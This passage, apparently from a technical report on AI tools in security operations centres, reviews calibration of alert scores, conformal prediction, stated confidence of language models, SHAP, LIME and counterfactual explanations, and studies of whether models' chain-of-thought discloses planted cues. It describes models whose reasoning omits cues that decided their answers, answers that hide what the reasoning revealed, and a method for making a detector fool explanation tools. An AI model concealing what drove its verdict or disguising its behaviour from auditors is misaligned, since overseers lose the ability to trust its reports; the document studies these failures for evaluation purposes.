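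Operators' own actions can also distort the outcomes that testers rely on, as when a nurse's prompt treatment makes a correct warning look false. In a SOC, the distortion often comes from alerts that nobody investigates. Suppose analysts investigate the high band, close the low band unread, and the software records every closed alert as harmless. The records will contain 64 attacks among 200 high-band alerts and none among 800 low-band ones, although 16 of the low-band alerts were attacks. An engineer who recalibrates from these records will change the low label from 2% to 0%. The team could avoid this by investigating a random sample of low-band alerts, but a sample of 100 would contain only about two attacks.

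### A sepsis score in use

Several of these problems appear in the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released it in 2018 to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at Michigan Medicine found 0.63, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. TechTarget reports that a later review by researchers at Northwell Health found 0.65.

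Part of the disagreement was about what the score predicts. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered the billing codes it used to identify sepsis imprecise and not what matters to patients. A probability has a definite meaning only when the event is specified, and two careful teams can get different results from the same score if they count different events.

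In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. It ranked patients much better than the first version, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. For each site, the researchers found the cut-off score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

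| Site | Visits with sepsis | Cut-off score | Scores above cut-off followed by sepsis within 12 hours | Followed by sepsis later in the stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 3% | 13% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 7.1% | 29 | 4% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 37 | 5% | 14% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 5% | 24% |

If the score were a calibrated percentage, sepsis would have followed at least 37% of the scores of 37 or more at Emory. It followed only 14%, and the share was below the cut-off at the other three sites too. The choice of time limit matters even more, since the share of correct warnings is roughly 3 to 6.5 times as high when counted over a whole stay as over 12 hours.

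Epic may never have meant its score as a percentage. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "not an absolute probability". But a number between 0 and 100 is easy to read as a percentage. Staff who change hospitals probably should not rely on their old sense of what a 30 means either, because 30 is twice the cut-off in Michigan and below the cut-off at Emory.

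The alerts may have influenced the outcomes in the four-site study. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria, and an alert can prompt staff to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the model look more accurate than it is. They note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and that every site already used the old version for alerts. The steady rate is reassuring, but alerts could still have changed which patients staff tested.

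Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by studying 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine while the software calculated scores without showing them to staff. They used the untuned version and a cut-off of 25. When they counted each hospital stay once, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for each true one. This common method relies on hindsight, because it takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When the researchers instead judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUC to 0.53, close to chance. The researchers think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

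### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single probability with a set of possible answers. For an alert, the set might be "harmless", "attack" or both. The method takes a model's probabilities and a batch of past alerts with known outcomes that the model did not train on. It works as follows for a coverage of 90%:

1. For each past alert, compute an error: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
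2. Find the smallest value that at least 90% of these errors do not exceed, with a small correction for the size of the batch.
3. For a new alert, put an answer in the set if its error would be no larger than that value.

The set will then contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated. The guarantee requires only that old and new alerts are exchangeable, which roughly means they are random draws from the same source. A change in the base rate or in attackers' methods can break the guarantee.

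Coverage is an average over all alerts, so it guarantees little about any single one. Suppose the past batch is the 1,000 alerts in the two-band example, with the correct labels of 32% and 2%. The 784 harmless alerts in the low band have an error of 0.02, and the 136 in the high band have an error of 0.32. Together they are 92% of the batch, so the value in step 2 is 0.32. Calling a high-band alert an attack would have an error of 0.68, which is above that value, so no set includes "attack". Every new alert is called "harmless", which is correct 92% of the time but misses every attack. An analyst who read "90% coverage" beside a high-band alert might think it was 90% likely to be harmless, when the true figure is 68%.

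Raising the coverage to 95% changes the high-band sets to "harmless or attack", while the low-band sets still miss all 16 attacks. An engineer could require 90% coverage separately for attacks and for harmless alerts, but with these two bands, every alert would then get both answers. That would meet the coverage requirement without giving the analyst any information. Conformal prediction can show that a model is unsure, but it cannot make a weak score better at separating attacks from harmless alerts.

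### Confidence stated by language models

A language-model agent may close an alert with "harmless, 85% confident". The number is the model's stated probability that its answer is correct, so it implies a 15% chance of an attack. Given the costs above, the analyst should investigate, even though the wording suggests there is no need to.

The number may not be worth using at all. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model asked for its confidence simply produces more text, drawing on what it has learned about how people express confidence rather than on how often its own answers are right. Small models seem to fit this description. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are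 correct.

Larger models vary a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released in 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and gave a probability that its answer was correct. Some questions needed exact arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others asked for a particular word in a famous book or for facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Five of the 15 models had worse (higher) Brier scores than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time.

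Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, scoring 0.367, although it was among the newest. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Within each model family, larger models did better than smaller ones released at the same time.

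The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Its figures barely support this, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had the same Brier score as Claude to three decimal places, and the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. The models differed widely, which is better evidence that buyers should test the particular model they intend to use. They should test it on alerts, because real attacks are much rarer in an alert queue than correct options are in a four-way question.

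A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple calculation on this activity gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether the model's answer is correct. The stated confidence depends on an almost unrelated pattern of activity, with a similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical. Adjusting the model so that its stated confidence followed the internal estimate reduced the calibration error. A SOC that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity, but it can record each stated confidence with the eventual outcome and recalibrate the numbers, as with any other score.

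### Telling operators how reliable a system is

Even a well-calibrated number has to help the person reading it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of telling people how reliable an AI is. Its 272 participants, recruited online, used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI's suggestions were correct for 32 of the 40. Participants practised on ten cases first and learned the right answer after every decision.

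| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion, and a note that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Suggestion, and the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy, and the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working without the AI. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve performance. This makes sense, because "right 80% of the time" is the same for every case, like putting 8% on every alert, so it doesn't help people decide which suggestions to reject.

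The gains were small, about one or two more correct answers out of 40. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so its members may have differed from the other participants.

With the two successful displays, people tended to follow the figures even when they were misleading. By design, four of the AI's eight errors came with misleadingly high figures for both confidence and accuracy on similar cases. Compared with people who saw only the suggestion, those who saw the AI's confidence had 2.8 times the odds of accepting these errors, and those who saw its accuracy on similar cases had 1.9 times the odds. When the figures were suitably low, both groups were more likely to reject the AI's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people corrected wrong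 AI advice more often when they saw probabilities (37.5%) than when they saw written explanations (16.2%).

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) presents the income study to doctors and recommends telling them how a system has performed on similar past cases, which it calls "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In the original data, though, accuracy on similar cases misled people only somewhat less than the AI's confidence did. The difference was not statistically significant, and both misled people more than the AI's suggestion alone. Showing accuracy on similar cases also did not lead to more correct answers than showing confidence. A SOC that wanted to show analysts the system's record on similar past alerts would also need to know how those alerts turned out, including the ones analysts closed without investigating.

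## Explaining a score by its input features

Security papers mostly use SHAP or LIME to produce feature attributions, such as the chart beside the Lisbon login. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the login that would have prevented the alert.

A hypothetical detector with two inputs is simple enough to work through by hand. It scores each login from 0 to 1 and raises an alert at 0.5 or above.

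| | Known device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Usual country | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Unusual country | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The Lisbon login comes from an unusual country on a new device, so it scores 0.85.

### SHAP

SHAP divides up the difference between a case's score and a baseline score, here 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. It has three steps:

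1. Start from the baseline, with neither feature.
2. Add the features one at a time and record how much each changes the score.
3. Repeat for every possible order and average the results.

Adding the country first raises the score by 0.20, and the device then adds 0.60. Adding the device first raises it by 0.10, and the country then adds 0.70. The country's average is 0.45 and the device's is 0.35. These are their Shapley values. For a set *F* of features, the value of feature *i* is:

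φᵢ = Σ over all *S* ⊆ *F* without *i* of [ |*S*|! · (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the model's score given only the features in *S*. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula gives additive shares with three properties. The shares add up to the score minus the baseline, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. According to *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), the importance measures then used for models built from many decision trees lacked the last property.

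An unusual country raises the score by only 0.20 when the device is familiar. Most of the increase in the Lisbon login's score comes from the combination of an unusual country and an unfamiliar device, but an analyst who sees bars of 0.45 and 0.35 might think that the country is alarming in itself. A detector that simply added 0.45 for the country and 0.35 for the device would produce the same chart for this login. However, it would also give every business traveller with a familiar laptop a score of 0.50 and raise an alert on each of them, which the original detector would not do.

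The baseline also needs a definition, because most models cannot run with the country missing. SHAP software usually fills the gap with values from a background set of other logins and averages the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof leaves the choice of *v* open. The calculation above assumes a background of office staff who sign in from their usual country on known devices. If the background is instead a sales team who always sign in from unusual countries on known devices, the baseline is 0.25, the country gets 0 and the device gets 0.60. Both charts are correct, but an analyst needs to know whether the one she is looking at compares the employee with office staff or with travellers.

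The computation needed for exact values grows quickly with the number of features. With 39 features there are about 550 billion combinations, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as features are added. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, samples combinations and estimates the shares by regression. TreeSHAP, the version in the Sandia deployment, uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values.

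Even TreeSHAP can be slow. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, timed it on detectors for attacks on internet-connected devices. Explaining 5,000 records took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost and nearly 12 minutes for a random forest, though both models combine many decision trees. Tolay also notes that TreeSHAP's default output for XGBoost is in log-odds, not probability, so an operator cannot read a contribution of 0.45 as 45 percentage points.

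### LIME

LIME fits a simple formula to the detector's behaviour near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching features off at random.
2. Run the detector on each copy and record its score.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Choose a few features and fit a linear formula to the weighted scores.
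5. Show the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). *L* measures how badly *g* matches the detector *f* on the copies, π sets the weight of each copy, and Ω penalises complexity in *g*.

The result depends on those weights. Suppose LIME fits a formula to the four logins in the table and halves a login's weight for each feature that differs from the Lisbon case. The coefficients are then 0.53 for the country and 0.43 for the device. If each difference instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients become 0.65 and 0.55. An analyst would not normally see which weighting was used.

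With the halved weights, the formula also predicts a score of −0.17 for a login with neither feature, which is impossible. No linear formula fits all four scores, because the effect of the country depends on the device. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model behaves this way near a case. They suggest showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits, which would let the analyst see the poor fit here. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. For example, a different random set of copies can lead to a different chart.

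### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to help people understand automated decisions, contest them or get a different result next time. Software searches for an altered case that gets a different result and is as close as possible to the real one. A common method is to minimise:

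λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *t*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the real case, *x*′ the altered one, *t* the target score and *d* the distance between the two cases. A larger λ puts more weight on reaching the target.

The Lisbon login would have scored 0.25 on a known device and 0.15 from the usual country, so either change alone would have prevented the alert. With the detector that adds its two effects, a known device would still have left the score at 0.50, and only the change of country would have prevented the alert. These counterfactuals therefore distinguish two detectors that have identical SHAP charts.

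Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals particularly suitable for SOCs because they suggest what to investigate. For example, the analyst could check whether the employee has just received a new laptop. But a counterfactual only describes how the detector behaves, and the detector can miss an attack. A thief in Lisbon using the employee's stolen laptop would score 0.25 and raise no alert.

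A detector with dozens of inputs may have many counterfactuals for one alert, and the choice of distance measure determines which one the analyst sees. Some may be useless to her. For example, the score might be lower if the account were ten years older, but that gives her nothing to check.

### Tests of faithfulness

Deletion tests remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. A large fall suggests that the model uses those features. Testers often also keep only the top features and check that the score stays high. In the Lisbon case, replacing the unusual country with the usual one lowers the score by 0.70, and replacing the new device with a known one lowers it by 0.60. SHAP ranks the features in the same order, so its chart would pass, although it can mislead an analyst about how the country alone affects the score. Deletion can also miss a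 feature that has a substitute. If either of two features is enough to produce the same high score, removing one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

Deletion can also produce impossible inputs. In a network record, the longest packet cannot be shorter than the average packet, and a non-TCP connection cannot have TCP-only flags. Replacing one value with the feature's average can break such rules. The detector was probably never trained on a record like that, so its score may reflect how unusual the record is more than the loss of the feature.

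In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) built versions of four attribution methods that take account of these rules. They compared standard LIME with their version in 12 combinations of dataset and detector, measuring faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's importance and the change in score when that feature was deleted. In 5 of the 12, the correlation had opposite signs for the two versions, so one seemed to follow the detector and the other seemed to contradict it. We can't tell from the experiment which result was right. The researchers changed the sampling and the rule-checking together, and they have not yet measured how often the deletion test itself broke the rules.

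Testers can avoid strange inputs by training a new model without the feature they want to test. Tolay did this with a feature called "Number", which dominated XGBoost's built-in importance ranking. The new model's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real, fell only from 0.985597 to 0.985574. Other features evidently carry the same information. But this result describes the new model, and an analyst with an alert from the original wants to know what the original did. It may still have relied heavily on "Number".

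Randomisation tests scramble what the model has learned and compute the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned. These tests catch methods that merely highlight striking parts of the input, but they miss explanations that change with the model and are wrong both before and after the scrambling. El-Mahmoud and colleagues trace such "sanity checks" to a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues.

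Stability tests make small changes to a case and check whether the explanation stays the same. Tolay slightly altered 100 records and kept only the altered versions that got the same label with nearly the same confidence. In the typical comparison, the explanation for XGBoost kept four of its top five features, while the explanations for the random forest and the single decision tree kept all five. A stable explanation can still be wrong. For example, a chart that attributed every alert to the country would be perfectly stable.

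Repeatability can also depend on how a method samples. In 6 of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' 12 cases, standard LIME chose the same top features on every run, while the version that followed the network rules had an average overlap of only 0.575, where 1 means identical.

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to use it on a model whose scoring rule the tester already knows. In a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so the tester can spot any error. A method that works on a simple formula may still fail on a large neural network.

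In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) checked attributions against the measured behavior of more complex models, neural networks trained on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They made 20 copies of a case, changed one feature by a different amount in each, and recorded whether higher values raised the model's output on average. They then tested whether the feature's attribution predicted the result. SHAP was close to random guessing, as was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline to the case. LIME and simpler local methods could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

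### The case against attributions

The argument that operators should not trust attributions has three premises:

1. Different methods give different explanations of the same score.
2. A model's builder can manipulate the explanation.
3. Even an honest and exact attribution may not show how the model would respond to a change.

If all three hold, an operator cannot safely infer a detector's behaviour from a chart alone.

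El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network on one intrusion dataset and found a correlation of −0.137 between the two rankings of features, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This disagreement does not prove that either method miscalculated. In the Lisbon example, SHAP and LIME give different numbers because they measure different things about the same four scores. But charts seldom include an explanation of what they measure, so an operator who sees both may not know why they differ.

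Manipulation works because LIME and many versions of SHAP test a model on artificial inputs. Suppose a vendor wants to hide that its detector relies on employees' nationality. The vendor can add a check for whether a login looks real, so that the detector uses nationality for real logins and the age of the device for artificial ones. LIME tests the detector mostly on artificial logins, so its explanation attributes the scores to the age of the device. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who demonstrated in 2020 that this method can fool both LIME and SHAP.

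They also prove that if an attribution method tests only valid inputs, two models that behave identically on valid inputs must get the same explanation. This suggests a defence, because a vendor could no longer disguise how its model works by making it behave differently on impossible records. But a record can obey every written rule and still look unlike real traffic, and the researchers have not tested their methods against attacks designed to mislead explanations. The danger is probably greatest for a buyer who cannot inspect the vendor's model, since a SOC that trains its own detector has little reason to manipulate the explanations.

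The support for the third premise is mathematical. Bilodeau and colleagues consider attribution methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the score minus the baseline, and when a model simply adds separate effects, each feature's share must depend only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Suppose an operator uses a feature's share to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "the score rises as this feature increases" and "the score falls". If the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks of moderate size, then:

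sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of a correct answer when one description or the other is true. Their sum is also 1 for someone who ignores the chart and tosses a coin.

For any behaviour near the case and any share for the feature, the proof constructs a model that has both. It adjusts the model's output far from the case, where some of the baseline examples lie. Two models can therefore show the same bar for a feature but respond in opposite ways when the feature changes.

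This worst-case result shows that an operator has no guarantee, but the models in the proof may be unlike those that training produces. The experiments with trained networks suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues found that even in a family of simple one-variable formulas, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

Features that carry the same information are also hard to rank by importance. Suppose "unusual country" and "unusual internet provider" nearly always occur together. Training might produce a detector that relies mainly on the country or an equally good one that relies mainly on the provider. A ranking that is accurate for each detector will reverse when retraining replaces one with the other, while a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of them. Reporting a tie is the only way to avoid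 both problems, but it leaves the ranking incomplete.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof of this and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces reversals to below 1%. The average suits an engineer who wants to know which features generally matter, but the analyst's alert came from one detector, which the average may describe badly.

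### Exact values, direct questions and simpler models

One reply is that the calculation can be exact. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a review that found TreeSHAP to be the dominant method for tree-based detectors in industry, partly because it is exact. Exactness removes the random variation that comes from sampling, but it does not refute the third premise, because the exact shares of 0.45 and 0.35 still do not show how the two features combine.

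The reply is much stronger for linear models, because changing a feature by a given amount has the same effect on the score at every input. An engineer can therefore work out the effect of any change from the feature's weight. Bilodeau and colleagues exclude linear models from their theorem for this reason.

They recommend that people with a specific question answer it directly by running the model many times on altered cases. To learn whether the device matters, an engineer can run the Lisbon login with a known device and see that the score is 0.25. Four runs cover every combination of features in the two-feature detector. A real detector has far too many combinations to try, but an analyst may care about only a few of them. The engineer needs access to the model and must still avoid impossible inputs.

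Another option is to use a model that people can read. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." If a rule raises an alert only for an unusual country on a new device, the operator knows why the alert was raised. In Tolay's main test, a single decision tree had an F1 score of 0.9854, against 0.9856 for XGBoost, although the usual objection to simple models is that they catch fewer attacks. The tree wrongly flagged 0.97% of harmless records, about the same rate as the detector in the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, so most of its alerts would also be false on a network where attacks are rare. One benchmark cannot show that the gap between the two models is always this small, but it gives a buyer good reason to ask for the comparison.

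Simple types of model can also become unreadable. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a linear model if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to its prediction. The same is true of a tree with thousands of branches. Additive models, which *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses to obtain Shapley values instantly, add up a separate effect for each feature. They are easier to read, but they would need an extra term for "unusual country and new device" to reproduce the detector in the table.

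### Tests on intrusion alerts

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to SOC work in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. They trained a neural network to label groups of real alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia as important or irrelevant. The network was right on 3,985 of 4,000 test cases, but about half of the cases were important, which makes the task much easier than a normal queue. They then explained 2,000 of its decisions with four methods, including DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input.

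| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Largest change in explanation among similar cases | Overlap with analysts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 0.675 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.525 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.474 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.341 |

To measure faithfulness correlation, the researchers replaced random groups of features with baseline values and compared the change in the network's output with the total importance the explanation had given each group. DeepLIFT clearly did best, but this is a deletion test and has the same weakness with unrealistic inputs.

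The last column measures how much each explanation overlaps with five features that SOC analysts considered important for judging an alert. The paper treats this list as the "ground truth", but a faithful explanation would score badly if the network relied on other features. The overlap therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and it was below half for SHAP. The study also reports the share of total importance that fell on the analysts' five features. For DeepLIFT, this share averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25, which is impossible if every share lies between 0 and 1. Positive and negative contributions probably cancelled out in some totals, in which case the average means little. The study did not test whether the explanations helped analysts judge alerts.

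No operators took part in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' tests either, and Tolay's research questions concern only the software. *UNAD+* (2026) applies LIME to a detector for unknown attacks. The paper argues that its explanations are plausible because they repeatedly name network features an analyst could interpret, but this is the researchers' own judgement of what an analyst would find useful.

In *PROVEX*, Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) explain alerts from a detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph, with links for events such as one program starting another. They studied a known attack on one machine. In the main deletion test, removing the links that the explanation highlighted lowered the model's probability by 0.82 on average, and keeping only those links lowered it by 0.15. When they removed the link that showed a web server starting a command shell, the anomaly score fell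 by 78% and the alert disappeared. Removing links with low importance lowered the score by 1% to 3%.

These results are good evidence that the explanations identified links the detector depended on in this attack. However, the test created an odd history in which a shell reads files even though nothing started it. The researchers also noticed that some explanation methods could pick different links when their starting values changed slightly, but did not measure how often this happened.

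Dhanuka and Rastogi call the explanations helpful on the basis of "feedback from peers and our own analysis", and acknowledge that they ran no formal study with analysts. Their error analysis shows why such a study matters. The detector flagged some rare but harmless events, including an unusual action by a maintenance process, and the explanation correctly showed which links had caused the alarm. An analyst might realise that this was a false alarm caused by routine maintenance, or might take the links as evidence of an attack.

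## Whether a model's written reasoning shows its real basis

A language-model agent can explain a verdict in sentences instead of charts. When it investigates the Lisbon login, it may first write several paragraphs of reasoning, called its chain of thought, about the distance from Toronto, the new device and the missing travel booking. It then gives its verdict, often with a short rationale for the analyst.

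A language model produces each word from the words before it, so written reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes before the verdict. A rationale written afterwards may still describe the basis of the verdict correctly.

A chain of thought is faithful if it meets two conditions:

1. It omits no decisive factor. If the agent would have called the login harmless without a certain severity label, the text mentions the label.
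2. The reasons it gives played a causal part. If the text cites the new device, the device helped to produce the verdict.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the second condition in two. Each step must matter to the answer, and the answer must depend on the reasoning as a whole. They also ask for sound logic, though they concede that a faithful text can describe faulty reasoning. A faithful text must describe the factors that mattered and how they fit together, but it need not describe every calculation inside the model.

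### The inserted-cue test

To check whether explanations omit a decisive factor, testers need to know that factor in advance, so they plant one. Suppose they take 100 alerts that an agent has judged benign and add the false line "severity: critical" to each record. They change nothing else and run the agent again, and it now judges 30 of the alerts malicious. Of the 30 explanations for those alerts, 9 mention the severity line, so the disclosure rate is 30%.

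The other 21 explanations might correctly cite an unusual hour or an unregistered device. But those facts were also in the record when the agent judged the alert benign, so they cannot explain why its judgment changed.

The omission can mislead her even when severity labels are usually right, because she may treat the agent's verdict as a second opinion on the detector's rating. If the agent only repeated the rating, she is counting one piece of evidence twice.

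The disclosure rate depends partly on whether testers account for verdicts that change by chance. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a few verdicts might change even without the planted line. If 5 of the 100 would have turned malicious on a second run anyway, the line caused only about 25 changes. If all 9 mentions were among those 25, the rate would be 36%. Testers can estimate the number of chance changes by running the unaltered alerts twice.

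They must also decide what counts as disclosure. "The alert is marked critical" mentions the label but doesn't reveal that the label was the reason for the decision. Under a stricter rule, an explanation would need a statement like "I am escalating this because of the critical rating", and fewer than 9 might pass.

The 70 verdicts that did not change provide little evidence about faithfulness, because the cue may have had no influence for the agent to disclose. A low disclosure rate is less worrying if the agent rarely follows the cue. An agent that followed it in 2 cases out of 100 and mentioned it in neither would have a disclosure rate of zero, but would mislead the analyst far less often than the agent above.

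### Results on exam questions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted a cue in prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by giving the correct option the same letter in every worked multiple-choice example. The models often chose that letter for the next question too. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the letter was wrong, and that the written reasoning defended the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. A post accompanying the 2023 paper, *Unfaithful explanations in chain of thought prompting*, cautions that the results do not "fully condemn" chain-of-thought prompting, since nobody had tried very hard to encourage faithfulness.

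Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added a suggested answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to each question and looked at cases where the model used it. In those cases, Claude's reasoning disclosed the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left the suggestion out tended to be longer, so an analyst should not take a long explanation as a sign of candour.

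*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The 498 questions came from two standard sets, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

Disclosure also varied with the type of cue. Models disclosed cues about consistency with an earlier answer least often (35.5% of the time), followed by the opinion of a supposed expert (53.9%). Both have close equivalents in a SOC, where an agent may see that a colleague dismissed the same kind of alert last week, or that a senior analyst has already written "looks benign" on the ticket.

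Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model reported harmful cues 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a model could fail to mention a severity label because the label is usually helpful.

Disclosure rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the cue about an expert's opinion, the methods agreed hardly more often than by chance. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come from the classification rather than the models.

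### Reasoning that the analyst never sees

These rates mostly describe the chain of thought, but an analyst may receive only the final report. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the reasoning and the visible answers separately for words related to the cue, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer the cue suggested.

| Where cue-related words appeared | Share of cases |
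|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the visible answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Models differed widely. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the cue only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers mentioned the cue.

The word search is crude because its keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could appear in reasoning about almost any science question. The reasoning is also much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain a keyword by chance. The cases probably also include some mistakes that the models would have made without a cue. For cues about an expert's opinion, the search found a relevant word somewhere in about 98% of cases, while the language model that judged much the same cases for *Lie to Me* counted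 only 53.9% as disclosures. Much of that gap may come from cases where a model mentioned the professor without acknowledging the professor's influence.

Even so, the difference between the two texts is large, and a SOC that reads only an agent's report will probably miss influences that the chain of thought would have revealed. The SOC may have access only to the report, because developers have reasons to withhold the full reasoning. For example, Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that competitors could use it to train their own models.

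### Cues that arrive in retrieved records

In most of these tests, the cue was part of the question, whereas a triage agent would more often find cues in the records it retrieves. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this situation. The researchers asked 15 downloadable models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each of the 5,000 test cases also included information about the user's views, for example that the user was liberal or conservative.

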